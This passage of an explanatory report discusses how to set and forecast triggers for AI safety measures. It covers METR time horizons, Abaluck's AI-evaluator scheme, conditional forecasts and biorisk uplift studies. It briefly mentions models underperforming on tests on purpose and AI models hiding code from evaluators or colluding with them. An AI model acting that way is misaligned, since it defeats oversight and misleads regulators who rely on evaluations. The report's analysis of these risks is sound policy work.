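There may still be time to write such rules. A separate RAND report's lead author told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

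### METR's time horizon

Tests for one dangerous capability can miss a general advance. The best-known general measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's probability of success is:

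*P*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*]

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the model will succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks. A threshold of "40 hours" therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the success rate.

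The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, though people often mistake it for how long an AI model can work alone. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task may take an employee who knows the code much less than two hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon, the length of the tasks models can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the longest measured horizon was about five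 hours at the start of the year, and the earlier trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December.

The measure nearly failed as an indicator this year because models improved beyond what its tasks could reliably measure. In May METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A government that had set a trigger at 40 hours would have had no reliable reading until METR added much longer tasks in November. Readings can also be late or missing, because an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR does not measure every important model. During the summer, its list of models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

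The exact values are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. If METR's professionals were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress, so a trigger tied to a fixed horizon could go off that much too early or too late. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

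That makes the trend more trustworthy than the level, although multiplying the time horizon by a given factor does not represent the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase.

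The time horizon's greatest weakness as a trigger is its link to harm. The traditional tasks have answers that a computer can check, but much real work does not. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November update also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These are Naam's reconstructions, not METR's measurements, but they are a reason not to treat a test score as a description of ordinary work.

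A week-long time horizon on software tasks is also poor evidence about weapons capabilities. It would be a reasonable trigger for rerunning Karnofsky's more specific tests, but not for deciding whether to release a model.

### When the evidence is inside the company

Even a well-defined capability can be hard for outsiders to verify. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than from something else, such as more chips.

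In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of the company, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on METR's finding that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so Cotra could not see most of the reasons for that finding.

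Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details could help competitors, but it means the public has to trust either the company or the few people it allows to see them. The word "expects" also makes the threshold a forecast. This usefully lets the company act before it has measured a doubling, but the threshold doesn't state how probable the doubling has to be, so two people could agree on a 60% chance and still disagree about whether Anthropic had reached it.

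### Observed incidents

Incidents are persuasive because nobody needs a theory to connect them to harm. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The disclosure added to the debate about whether to slow AI down.

The number five is hard to interpret as an indicator, though, because it depends on how many people tried, how many of them Anthropic caught, and what it chose to publish. If the count rose to ten next year, misuse might have doubled, or the company might have become better at finding it. A rule that penalised companies for every reported incident would reward those that stopped looking. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring reports and punishing concealment more severely than the incident.

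Incidents work best as triggers for harms that are frequent and limited, such as fraud, because a government can learn from the early cases and still prevent most of the damage. With an engineered pandemic, the first successful attack might itself be catastrophic. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, therefore calls for clear triggers that lead to action before a crisis.

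### Using a forecast as the indicator

A forecast can move before any test result does, because a forecaster can take account of what a company is about to build. Abaluck proposes to regulate AI companies on this basis. A government agency or its contractor would run a group of AI models, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The scheme would work as follows:

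1. Each evaluator independently estimates the probability of specific disasters if the company carries on as planned, over the next one, three, six and twelve months.
2. A dashboard shows regulators how these probabilities change.
3. If the overall risk passes a set level, the company pauses the development of more advanced models while people carry out an extensive audit.
4. The company resumes when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

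Abaluck argues against waiting for a demonstrated capability because the capability may be a poor proxy for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in something nobody measured. A company might test its model thoroughly for biological knowledge while the model was becoming able to improve its successors. An evaluator with access to the research notes could raise its risk estimate before anyone had designed the right test. The argument is strongest for automated AI research, which could create new risks faster than people can write tests for them. It is weaker for weapons advice, where testers know what to look for and can examine the model before release.

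It is unknown whether the evaluators would be accurate. Abaluck finds that AI forecasters still trail the best human ones, and he would supplement them with human forecasts until they catch up. He would first test them on more frequent events, such as release dates, test scores and minor security incidents. This is a good start, but success there might not carry over to catastrophes, and forecasts of catastrophes get almost no feedback. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk of a disaster in the next year at 1% and the true figure is 5%. A year without a disaster would have a 95% probability, compared with 99% if the evaluator were right, so it would be little evidence of which figure is correct. A pause would provide even less evidence, because nobody could score a forecast of what would happen if the company carried on as planned.

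Companies would also have reasons to hide evidence. Abaluck suggests audits, large fines, the loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability for serious concealment. These measures might deter lying, but researchers who know that a regulator's software reads their notes could discuss worrying results in person. AI models might also hide code from the evaluators or collude with them. Abaluck would use evaluators from several developers and keep companies from knowing which ones, but he concedes that preventing all evasion by models is probably impossible.

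To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would publish only their probabilities, and only regulators would see the explanations. The public might therefore learn that the estimated risk had risen from 3% to 6%, and that a company had to stop work as a result, without learning why the estimate had risen.

Finally, there is no agreed level of risk for triggering the pause. Abaluck says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action, and leaves the rest to further analysis. A regulator would still not know what to do about a forecast of 1% or 5%. The forecast also depends on how risks are combined. Abaluck mentions using the largest single risk as the headline figure, but with five independent risks of 4% each, that figure would be 4%, while the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%.

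Abaluck also accepts that the forecast can show continuing is dangerous without showing which remedy would help most. A pause is a reasonable default when the danger is high and nobody yet knows the cause, but it is a drastic response to a problem that one additional safeguard might fix.

### Combining the indicators

| Indicator | Link to harm | When it moves | Who can verify it | How a company could game it |
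|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weak | Before training | Auditors with access to chip and power records | Use more compute after training |
| Measured capability | Moderate to close, depending on the test | Once there is a model to test | Outside testers, if the company admits them | Make a weak attempt at the test |
| Observed incidents | Closest | Usually after release | Investigators, for the incidents that come to light | Look less hard or fail to report |
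| Forecast probability of harm | Close, if the forecast is accurate | Possibly before the model exists | Hardly anyone, for rare disasters | Keep evidence from the forecasters |

Each indicator should be used only for decisions where its weaknesses are acceptable. Compute can determine which developers must undergo testing. A forecast can trigger lengthy preparations that the company can later cancel. Measured capability should normally determine whether a company may release a model, because testers can show the company what they found. A serious incident should reopen that decision, even if the tests and forecasts were reassuring.

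When two indicators bear on the same decision, someone must also decide whether one alarm is enough. Suppose the invented company adds a second panel, as good as the first and free of charge. If the two panels' errors are independent, the results at a starting probability of 30% are:

| Rule for starting the programme | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel only | 20% | 20% | $27.2 million |
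| Either of two panels raises an alarm | 4% | 36% | $24.0 million |
| Both panels raise an alarm | 36% | 4% | $30.4 million |

The company should act on either alarm, because a miss would be much worse for it than a false alarm. Requiring both alarms would be worse than having no second panel. Requiring both would make more sense for a step that would do great harm if taken by mistake, such as an industry-wide pause, unless a miss would do even more harm.

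The benefit depends on the panels making different mistakes. If they studied the same test results and always reached the same verdict, adding the second panel would leave the average cost at $27.2 million. A company that already has a capability test would therefore gain more from forecasters who look at other evidence than from a second team that interprets the same scores.

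## Writing the forecast question

Whichever indicator a company uses, its forecasters need a question whose answer everyone will later agree on. In the running example, the head of safety might begin with "Could our next model help someone make a biological weapon?" Two forecasters who expect the same things to happen could give very different answers to this question. One might say 95%, because almost any model can explain a page of a biology textbook, while the other might say 5%, because few beginners would succeed in making a weapon whatever advice they had.

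To compare their answers, and to score them afterwards, the company needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event occurred.

### The five parts of a question

Abaluck, who wants regulators to act on forecasts of disaster, argues that each question should be as exact as a contract on a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi. His template specifies a condition, an outcome with a severity threshold, a date, a scope, and the model's causal role. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI makes a future GPT-7 generally available before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people. The incident can happen anywhere in the world, but it must happen by 1 June 2029, and access to GPT-7 must be a "but-for or substantial contributing factor".

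The invented company needs a different question. Its $200 million loss depends on whether the model has the dangerous capability, and it would have to hold such a model back even if nobody ever planned an attack. Suppose the company is choosing on 1 January 2027 and the model is due on 1 October. With illustrative numbers, it could fill in the template like this:

| Part | The company's wording | Ambiguity removed |
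|---|---|---|
| Condition | The company trains the model as now planned, and testers get a version without safeguards | Whether to allow for a change of plan, or for refusals that hide what the model can do |
| Outcome and severity | The share of people who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks, about as hard as making a virus, is at least 20 percentage points higher with the model | How much "help" counts |
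| Date | The trial ends by 1 October 2027 | When the model must show the capability |
| Scope | 150 students with almost no laboratory experience | Who "someone" is |
| Causal role | The comparison is with a random half of the students, who have the internet but no AI | Whether the model gets credit for what a search engine could have done |

People who write forecast questions often forget to say what they are comparing the AI system with. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers describe a trial by naming the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative to the system. The usual shorthand is "uplift", but some researchers use that word for any improvement in people's performance and others only for gains in dangerous capability.

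Small changes to the outcome in a forecast question can reverse the answer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts planned simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had a pre-release AI model and others had only ordinary internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were model-assisted. In biology, they rated 19% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level instruction or better, well above the researchers' 10% threshold. Yet the model did not materially improve the biological plans. A material improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. For biology, the answer was therefore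 yes to "Will the model give expert-level instructions?" but no to "Will the model make novices' plans materially better?"

Stating the test condition is just as important. The model gave material help with radiological plans, so Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. To give a useful answer, a forecaster would have needed to know whether the question meant the model with or without the added safeguards.

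Abaluck's example still has some problems. He lists refusal training, identity checks on customers and tiered access as examples of enhanced safeguards, so people could disagree about whether a release with only two of the three qualifies. If OpenAI released the model on 1 January 2028, the forecast would cover 17 months of use, but a release on 31 May would leave only 12. Replacing the fixed end date with "within 12 months of release" would solve this. The causal test is harder to fix. "But-for" means that the disaster would not have happened without the model. If an attacker used three interchangeable models, each might be a substantial contributing factor even though none was necessary. Investigators might also need years to establish the cause, so the question should name who will judge it and when they will decide.

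In its question, the company should state that the measured difference determines the answer. With about 75 people in each group, chance alone can move that difference by ten percentage points or so, and a model whose true effect is exactly 20 points would measure below 20 points about half the time. The company should also state who will run the trial and what happens if it finishes late. Its public commitment should use the same definition as the question. If the commitment leaves the verdict to the head of safety's judgement, even a perfect forecast of the trial could be a poor forecast of whether the company will have to hold the model back.

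### Why pausing can appear to cause harm

Even with a precise condition, a forecast question can mislead readers. The correct answer to "How likely is serious harm if the company pauses?" depends partly on why the company would have paused, because companies don't pause at random. Readers can mistake that answer for an estimate of what a pause would do.

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. In 100 of them the technology is dangerous, warning signs appear, and the company usually pauses. In the other 900 the technology is fairly safe and the company seldom pauses. A pause halves the chance of serious harm in both kinds of future.

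| | Company pauses | Company continues |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous futures | 80 futures, harm in 20 (25%) | 20 futures, harm in 10 (50%) |
| Safer futures | 100 futures, harm in 1 (1%) | 800 futures, harm in 16 (2%) |
| All futures | 180 futures, harm in 21 (12%) | 820 futures, harm in 26 (3%) |

Pausing halves the risk of harm in every row of the table, yet the probability of harm is 12% if the company pauses and 3% if it continues. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but anyone who read them as advice would wrongly conclude that pausing makes harm nearly four times as likely.

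To learn how much pausing would reduce harm, the company can compare always pausing with never pausing across all 1,000 futures. If it always paused, there would be harm in 25 of the dangerous futures and 9 of the safer ones, or 3.4% of the total. If it never paused, there would be harm in 50 and 18, or 6.8%. Pausing would therefore reduce the risk of harm by 3.4 percentage points.

If *w* stands for the kind of future, the two calculations are:

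- conditional: sum of *P*(harm | pause, *w*) × *P*(*w* | pause)
- causal: sum of *P*(harm | pause, *w*) × *P*(*w*)

The two calculations differ only in the weight they give to dangerous futures, which make up 44% of the futures in which the company pauses but only 10% of all futures. The causal calculation works here because the table includes everything that affects both the decision and the harm, but nobody can draw up such a complete table for the real world.

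In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes how one of its staff asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damage. The model's estimate was about 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced models, and about 8% if it didn't. The estimates differed because, according to the model's reasoning, Congress would pass such a law only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. The model put the chance of such a law at 1.5%. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned answer to the wrong question, and worse than useless to a policymaker who sees only the 62% and 8% estimates.

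The invented company could mislead itself in the same way. If it follows its panel's advice, it starts the safeguard programme only after an alarm, so safeguard programmes and dangerous models tend to occur together. An outsider comparing a hundred such companies might wrongly conclude that the programmes make models dangerous.

### Asking about the choice itself

The misleading gap appears when forecasters learn something new about the world from the decision. The company can shrink it by giving them everything the chief executive will know on the day of the choice, including unpublished test results. In the table, a forecaster who already knew the future was dangerous would learn nothing more from the decision to pause, and would correctly say that pausing cuts the risk from 50% to 25%. The question should state the date of this information, so that forecasters don't imagine that an alarming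 discovery in March led to a pause in April.

It also helps to ask about a decision that someone will make soon, because that leaves less time for an outside event to cause both the decision and the harm. But a close deadline is not enough by itself. In FutureSearch's example, Congress had only weeks left to act, which was one reason Opus 5 inferred that a pause would take an enormous shock. The model was guessing from the outside why a legislature might change its mind. There would be much less to guess if a chief executive were choosing between two options this afternoon and could reasonably pick either.

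FutureSearch adds that the decision should be hard to reverse. If the company could continue today and pause next week, a forecast for "continue" would include some futures in which it pauses. A question about pausing should therefore specify how long the pause will last and what the company will do meanwhile.

The same forecaster should then estimate the outcome under each option. If an optimist forecast the result of pausing and a pessimist forecast the result of continuing, the difference would mostly reflect their temperaments. For the company, a paired question might read:

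> On 1 January 2027 the chief executive will either pause training for six months or continue as planned. You have the same information as the chief executive. Treat each option as a separate hypothetical. What is the probability of the defined harm by 1 January 2029 if the company pauses, and if it continues?

FutureSearch uses similar wording, asking the forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to account for other people's reactions. A rival might copy the pause or use the six months to overtake the company, so a forecast that held the rival's behaviour fixed would miss part of the pause's effect. If the forecaster still gives a higher probability of harm for the pause, the company should ask why. "A less careful rival would take the lead" is a causal reason, but "You would only pause if you had seen something terrible" means that the forecaster is still answering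 the conditional question.

Comparing risk forecasts for two scenarios does not necessarily isolate the effect of one factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a weekly updated dashboard of AI models' risk forecasts, includes forecasts for scenarios in which progress is faster or slower than expected. But faster progress might come with weaker regulation or fiercer competition, and the difference between the forecasts would include their effects.

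FutureSearch says its method comes from practice and has no theory behind it. The method suits decisions such as whether to fund a charity's application, where one person decides soon, already has the file and cannot get the money back. The pause in legislation met almost none of these conditions, and FutureSearch did not claim to have fixed that example. Other remedies, such as controlling for common causes or making the choice at random, are also partial, and no company would sensibly decide at random whether to pause a dangerous project. A paired forecast of a large political choice is better treated as structured advice than as a measurement.

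### The 2025 study of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, put conditional questions of this kind to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The generalists qualified by doing well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory work only, and more than three-quarters had doctorates.

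Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 situations in which AI had reached some capability by early 2026, and for situations with added safeguards. The outcome did not require AI to have played any part, which makes the question easier to settle than Abaluck's because nobody has to determine whether a chatbot contributed to an epidemic. AI's contribution has to be inferred from the difference between the forecasts.

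| Situation | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these safeguards together to remove nearly all of the added risk in the influenza situation. Their 0.4% forecast was not for a world in which AI had matched the virologists, so it would be wrong to conclude that the safeguards reduce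 the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virus experiments. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to measure how well human teams did, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team by April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second capability on its list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

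A government that had planned its safeguards around the median date would have been more than five years late. If it had tied them to the test result instead, its trigger would already have been met when the study came out.

The true risk was not necessarily 1.5% once AI had passed the test, although an individual forecaster's estimates must be consistent. Someone who put the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI passed, must have thought a pass at most 20% likely, because 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%. On learning that AI had passed, that person should apparently raise their estimate to 1.5%.

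But the 1.5% was a conditional forecast. Experts who expected the result after 2030 may have assumed that a model able to pass by early 2026 would come with many other advances, such as the ability to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. If the test was easier than they thought, a pass would be weaker evidence of danger. A later survey by the same institute is consistent with this. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028 for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but forecasts had not risen fivefold to 1.5%.

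### What researchers have measured since

AI models' scores on the virology test have continued to rise. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship model a score of about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from the model.

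AI also helps beginners with biology that they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each participant worked alone on safe tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. That difference could easily be chance. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that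 the researchers tracked, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from the models of that summer, but not against a moderate one.

Forecasters had expected much higher success rates. Before the results came out, the median forecasts in Parry and colleagues' survey were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Of the 65 participants who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

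Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice about a step that required no laboratory skill. This is another explanation for a result that many people took as evidence that laboratory biology depends on hands-on skill a chatbot cannot teach. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger effect. Nobody can be sure until someone runs it, because people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the lab work even with the right ones.

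These results show why the company's question specifies laboratory work. If it had asked only whether novices would do better "at biology" with AI, it would have resolved as yes based on the computer study and probably no based on the laboratory trial, even though both tested models from about the same period.

### Linking rare harms to earlier events

Forecasters learn little by waiting to see whether a 0.3% annual risk comes true, so they can ask about earlier and more frequent events and estimate how much each one would change the probability of the rare harm. Abaluck would apply his five-part template to these intermediate events too. Besides release dates and test scores, he suggests asking how much an AI model can speed up the training of another model, or how many people it can persuade, on a fixed budget, to do something costly such as buying a product. These questions resolve within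 months, so forecasters can build a track record on them.

For biological risk, the chain runs from a test score to a beginner's success in the laboratory, then to a working weapon, an attempted attack, and finally an epidemic. Events later in the chain are better evidence about the harm, but they can be observed less often.

Tests are cheap to run and can be repeated often, but their scores are now little help in identifying dangerous models. Suppose a hundred companies like the invented one are each developing a model, and thirty of those models will be dangerous. If all thirty would beat the experts on a virology test, and so would 68 of the 70 harmless ones, a pass raises the probability of danger only from 30% to 31%. A much harder test could separate the models again, though the laboratory trial shows that a high score on paper may not carry over to practical work.

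A laboratory trial is a better guide, but it leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker might have more time, money or training than a student volunteer.

The later links have hardly any data, so researchers rely on judgement. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. With that fivefold difference in laboratory success, the median forecast of a major outbreak roughly doubled, to 0.7%. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert opinion and comparisons with similar events to estimate that the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled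 another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen and also helped with planning. For each additional percentage point of people able to make a pathogen, that increase is about four times what Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected. The help with planning may explain part of the gap, as may the difficulty of guessing how many capable people would want to attack.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more careful way to collect such guesses. It divides an attack into steps and has experts estimate the values for each step at several levels of AI capability, giving a range along with each best guess. The experts first work alone, then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. This makes it easier to see which step they disagree about, but it does not supply the missing data. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report,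 nobody yet knows whether superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability would help with one step of a cyberattack.

Errors in the links also multiply. If the estimate for each of four links is too high by a factor of two, the final probability is sixteen times too high. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the typical error in the final probability is closer to fourfold. Even a fourfold error would be enough to move the invented company from one side of its break-even probability to the other.

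Forecasters with a good record on one link may not forecast the next one well. They expected AI to succeed on the virology test more than five years later than it did, and then expected about five times as many AI-assisted novices to succeed in the laboratory as actually did. Raising the laboratory forecast to correct for the earlier underestimate of AI would have made it less accurate. The company should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of event.

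The forecast question should also ask forecasters, before each result arrives, what they would believe after every possible outcome. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the laboratory trial, wanted the survey partly to get these answers in advance. Written answers make it harder for people to decide afterwards that an inconvenient result was never important.

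## Setting the level and the lead time for action

Once the company has a clear forecast question, it must decide which answer would make it act, and how early. Suppose capability evaluations of a nearly finished version of the model can give a reliable result three months before release. The model is due on 1 October 2027, so the result arrives on 1 July. The safeguard programme takes nine months, so if the company waited for the result before starting, it would finish on 1 April 2028, six months after release.

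Testing earlier versions of the model would help only if they already had the capability. To cover the remaining gap, the company needs a forecast on 1 January of what its testers will find on 1 July. Such a forecast is much easier to make than one of the year in which AI will match human researchers, because it covers only six months and one model that the company is already building.

### Whose losses count

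The break-even probability of 20% is based only on the $200 million that a late start would cost the company. But a late start could also harm other people, because thieves might steal the model before the safeguards were ready, or the company might lose patience and release it anyway.

Suppose a late start with a dangerous model carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing the public $180 billion, and starting on time would prevent it. The average harm to the public is then $1.8 billion, which brings the total loss to $2 billion. The break-even probability falls to 40/2,000 = 0.02, or 2%.

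If the forecast is 10%, waiting costs the company $20 million on average, half the price of the programme, so its shareholders would prefer to wait. With the public's losses included, waiting costs $200 million on average, five times the price of the programme. The company and the public would disagree about whether to wait at any forecast between 2% and 20%, and better forecasting would not settle this, because they already agree on the probability.

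Abaluck argues for outside regulation partly because AI companies do not bear all the harm from a disaster. A regulator could require them to act at 2%. It could also make them pay for any harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If the company in this example is worth $10 billion, a 1% chance of losing everything adds only $100 million to its average loss, and its break-even falls only to about 13%. A company should publish the losses it used to set its level. Otherwise, a reader who sees "20%" may assume that the company has taken the public's safety into account.

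### Why most starts may be unnecessary

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives exactly 20% to five companies in this position, and all five start the programme. On average, one of them has a dangerous model and the other four have bought safeguards they did not need. Four unneeded starts in five are reasonable here because the five programmes together cost $200 million, as much as one late start would have. If the companies had insisted on fewer false alarms, they would have waited at probabilities where starting was cheaper on average. At the public's level of 2%, 49 unneeded starts in 50 would be equally reasonable.

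These figures describe forecasts exactly at the threshold. Companies with higher forecasts will also start programmes, and a larger share of them will need the safeguards. If the forecasts that trigger programmes average 50%, about half the programmes will be necessary. A company should work out this share beforehand and tell its board, because a board that expects every programme to be necessary may abandon the trigger after the first one that isn't.

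People often tolerate fewer false alarms than the cost-loss rule would allow. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, discuss a British trial of extreme-rainfall warnings. Flooding followed only 9 of 36 advisories in the areas studied. Emergency responders indicated that they could feasibly only raise awareness if fewer than 70% of alarms were correct.

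They may have had good reasons, since a false alarm can cost more than the wasted work. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add an extra cost for acting in vain, such as damage to an organisation's reputation or the expense of putting supplies back into storage. If *C* is the cost of acting, *L* the loss from failing to act and *E* this extra cost, the break-even probability becomes:

(*C* + *E*) / (*L* + *E*)

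If an unneeded programme cost the company another $10 million in lost investor confidence, its break-even would rise from 20% to 24%. *E* can also be negative. If the unused safeguards would save the company $20 million on a later model, the break-even would fall to 11%.

### A cheap first step

The company can also do something between spending $40 million and waiting. For $5 million it could hire a core team, book an outside laboratory and write the specifications. This would cut the remaining work from nine months to six, so if the July tests found the capability, the safeguards would be three months late instead of six. Assume that halving the delay also halves the cost of lateness, to $100 million. The average costs are now:

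- wait: *p* × $200 million
- take the first step, then wait for the tests: $5 million + *p* × $100 million
- start the full programme: $40 million

The first step beats waiting when *p* is above 0.05. The full programme beats the first step only when *p* is above 0.35.

| Probability of a dangerous model | Wait | First step | Full programme | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4 million | $7 million | $40 million | Wait |
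| 10% | $20 million | $15 million | $40 million | First step |
| 30% | $60 million | $35 million | $40 million | First step |
| 50% | $100 million | $55 million | $40 million | Full programme |

At 30%, starting the full programme was the right choice when the only alternative was to wait, but now the first step is cheaper. If the public's losses count, and the first step halves those too, both levels fall to a tenth of their former values, to 0.5% for the first step and 3.5% for the full programme.

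The first step also makes the specialist panel more useful. At a starting probability of 30%, the company should start the full programme after an alarm and take only the first step if there is no alarm. This lowers the average cost with the panel from $27.2 million to $24.3 million.

These results depend on how much time the $5 million saves. If it reduced the cost of acting late only to $150 million, the first step would be the best choice only at probabilities between 10% and about 23%. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues recommend varying every estimate in this way to see when the decision changes.

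The company can also attach a different kind of trigger to each level. An automatic trigger starts the action when the threshold is reached, without a further decision, while a review trigger requires someone to reconsider whether to act. An automatic trigger suits the $5 million step, because a mistake would cost relatively little and a month of argument would use up much of the time the step is meant to save. For the full programme, the chief executive may reasonably want a review, but the rule should set a deadline for the decision.

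### Stopping levels, reviews and margins

The company needs a lower level for stopping the full programme than for starting it, because forecasts move up and down. If its forecast went from 34% to 36% to 33% over three months, a single level at 35% would make the company start the programme and cancel it a month later.

The difference also has a financial reason, since the company cannot recover money it has already spent. Suppose it is halfway through the programme, with $20 million still to pay, and would lose the team and have to begin again if it cancelled. Carrying on costs $20 million and stopping risks $200 million, so it should continue unless the probability falls below 10%. When it has only $10 million left to pay, the stopping level is 5%. If the company could keep the finished work and resume quickly, stopping would be less risky, so the level would be higher.

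A brief dip should not stop the programme either. The company could require two successive forecasts below the stopping level before stopping, much like Abaluck's rule for ending a pause.

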